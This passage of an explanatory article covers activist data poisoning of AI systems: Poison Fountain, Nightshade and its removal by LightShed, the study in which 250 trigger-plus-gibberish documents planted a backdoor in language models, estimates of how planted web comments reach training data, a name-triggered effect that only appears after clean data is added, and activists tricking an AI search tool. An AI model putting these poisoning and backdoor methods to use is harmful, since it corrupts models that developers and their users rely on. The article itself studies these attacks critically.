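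The researchers did find one page from a similar tool, Nepenthes, in a finished training dataset. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. The page, which included a garbled sentence about the Red Sox and the Dutch, was among more than 443 million documents they searched in FineWeb. The part of FineWeb they could search predates Poison Fountain.

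### Nightshade and the artists' tools

Fewer than 5 percent of the 3,312 anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues counted on Reddit involved Poison Fountain or similar poisoning of text and code. Image tools were far more popular. Glaze, released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture that hide the artist's style from a model. Nightshade, released in January 2024, alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns a wrong connection between words and images. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

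A few altered images can have a large effect because even an enormous training set may contain few pictures of any one subject. Fewer than 100 Nightshade images could corrupt the output of Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, for a single prompt.

*Nightshade* (2023), the paper behind the tool, presents it as a way to make companies respect requests not to copy. Disney, for example, might treat its pictures of Cinderella so that a company that trained on them without permission would damage its own model's ability to draw her. The company could avoid the damage by leaving the pictures alone or paying for clean ones. If it recognised and discarded the treated pictures, Disney would still have succeeded, because the company would not be training on them. Poison Fountain, by contrast, achieves nothing when a company discards its output, because its purpose is to get models to learn from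 that output.

*LightShed*, a 2025 paper, describes a method that recognised 99.98 percent of Nightshade images, without mistaking any untreated image for a treated one, and then removed the alteration. The researchers could train their system to spot the changes because the public tools let them make as many examples as they wanted. A company that finds a treated picture can now clean it and train on it anyway.

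The University of Cambridge, where some of the team worked, said the researchers published the method so that artists would know about the weakness. An artist can't take back a picture that is already online, and a company can try new cleaning methods on it for years. Nightshade may still discourage a developer who doesn't want the extra work, but artists can't rely on it to keep a determined company from using their pictures.

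### The study of 250 documents

The best-known figure on data poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

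The researchers tried to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when someone uses a trigger. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet poisoning it took no more documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data.

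If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant as models grow, bigger models are easier targets. Their developers collect more data from more places, which gives the attacker more chances to insert the documents without having to write more of them. A few volunteers could write 250 documents, but not 155,000.

The models otherwise behaved normally, though. A backdoor is designed to leave ordinary behaviour alone, so users who never type the trigger never see the gibberish. Making a model worse at everything is a different task. An unusual trigger phrase is probably easy to teach because only the poisoned documents contain it, while a false claim about baseball or a common programming function has to compete with a huge number of true ones. Poison Fountain's errors also vary between documents and share no trigger, so the figure of 250 is of little use in estimating how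 much of its output would hurt a model.

Popular accounts often miss this distinction. An April 2026 article in The Conversation, which SoylentNews excerpted, said that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of AI models "of any size". Souly and colleagues tested models with at most 13 billion parameters. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

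### Getting the poison in, and diluting it

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text that an outsider adds to other people's websites ends up in training data. The researchers simulated this on saved copies of web pages, without posting anything. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. Text extraction preserved 72 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those got past the filters. Planted comments would therefore reach the training data through 0.13 percent of all pages.

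At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset, and about 6,300 of those pages would have a comment section. Doing this by hand would take a lot of work, but a program could do it easily.

The same researchers then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse, and the models picked up the preference. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15 percent. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so this is only weak evidence that larger models lose more of the effect.

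Diluting poison with clean data can also make it stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

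Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so a model trained on them alone has no reason to connect German with the name. The clean lists have the same task without the name, and this contrast teaches the model that the name matters. Examining the poisoned lists one by one would therefore reveal only numbers, and training a test model on them alone would reveal nothing wrong.

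This is a serious problem for companies that screen data in separate batches. The effect helps Poison Fountain much less because it needs a trigger and clean data of the same kind. Unrelated data did not produce it. The experiments also tested only fine-tuning, a later stage of training for which companies often choose or commission the examples. Activists have far less access to that data than to the open web.

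### Whether activists have harmed a deployed model

No public evidence shows that activists have measurably harmed a deployed model by poisoning its training data. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output they collected, and no company has reported such damage. A small loss of quality would be hard to notice and harder to trace, so some harm may have gone undetected. Poison Fountain's supporters say they want to make AI systems worse, but the available systems have so far kept improving.

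Activists have fooled AI search tools. Members of r/poisonai, a Reddit community created in January 2026, post absurd news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the community had 45,000 subscribers, and one of its headlines was that vanilla soy lattes are legally "three bean soup". In June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist told users that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The answer cited a fake news article alongside an unrelated ABC News report, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" the tool, and corrected the result.

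Poisoning an AI search tool is different from poisoning training data. The tool looks up web pages when a user asks a question and writes its answer from them, so one or two bad pages can spoil an answer. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which as few as 13 words on a site like Reddit were often enough to make AI agents pass on spam. The company can fix the answer by dropping the bad pages. False material absorbed in training affects the model's weights, and removing its influence may require more training.

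Press coverage often treats poisoning search answers and poisoning training data as the same thing. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) quotes Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, who calls the attacks "pretty effective". The rabies story is good evidence of that for search, but a wrong search answer doesn't show that the model itself was damaged. Ford also compares the poisoners to brands that plant flattering text to influence AI answers. The brands have more money and a longer-lasting reason to continue.

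### Self-defence, protest or sabotage

In his 2025 conference talk *Fighting Fire with Venom*, Sullivan argues that poisoning can be self-defence. Websites can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to avoid certain pages, but nothing forces crawlers to comply, and Sullivan says many AI companies ignore the file or interpret it loosely. He proposes identifying these crawlers and serving them altered or misleading pages. A site owner can reasonably call this self-defence if it targets only crawlers that ignored a clear request and is meant only to protect the site's own content.

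Poison Fountain goes well beyond that, because its creators want to damage any model that trains on its output, whether or not the developer copied anything from the participating websites. Website owners who only want to withhold their content can try blocking crawlers, as more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to do by July 2025. But blocking fails against crawlers that disguise themselves, which is part of the appeal of poisoning.

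The Conversation's article describes poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience and compares it with Rosa Parks' refusal to give up her seat. The comparison is weak for Poison Fountain. Parks acted in public under her own name and accepted arrest, while Poison Fountain's members are anonymous and their method works only if its targets don't notice. The article's other comparison, with hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes, fits better because that was sabotage for a cause and it directly affected the guests.

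In the Polish essay *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that poisoning training data counts as resistance. He argues that tricking a model is fairly easy, but that it is hard to see how this opposes the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made junk online. Poison Fountain arguably adds to that flood, since its pages are machine-made junk too. Its creators could answer that they are trying to slow AI development, not to improve the web, but they have no evidence yet that the project is working.

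If poisoning did work, users would suffer before the companies did. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage to hospitals, banks and ordinary people who rely on these systems. Faulty code is one example. More than half of the Poison Fountain code that Zhang and colleagues checked had broken logic, which can run without an error message and give wrong results. Programmers can more easily catch a call to a function that doesn't exist, because it usually fails at once.

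Poisoning would probably also harm some developers more than others. OpenAI or Google can pay for better filters and buy licensed data. Universities and small companies depend more on public collections such as Common Crawl, where researchers have found poisoned data. A campaign against the most powerful AI companies could therefore do the most damage to their weakest competitors.

The law on data poisoning is unsettled. According to an article in The Conversation, American and British computer-misuse laws might apply to people who poison data, and interfering with a model would probably breach the company's terms of service. The EU's AI Act requires developers to take measures to prevent and detect poisoning. Someone who publishes nonsense on their own website may have a better defence than someone who plants it on other people's. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against r/poisonai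 because the community is "clearly satire".
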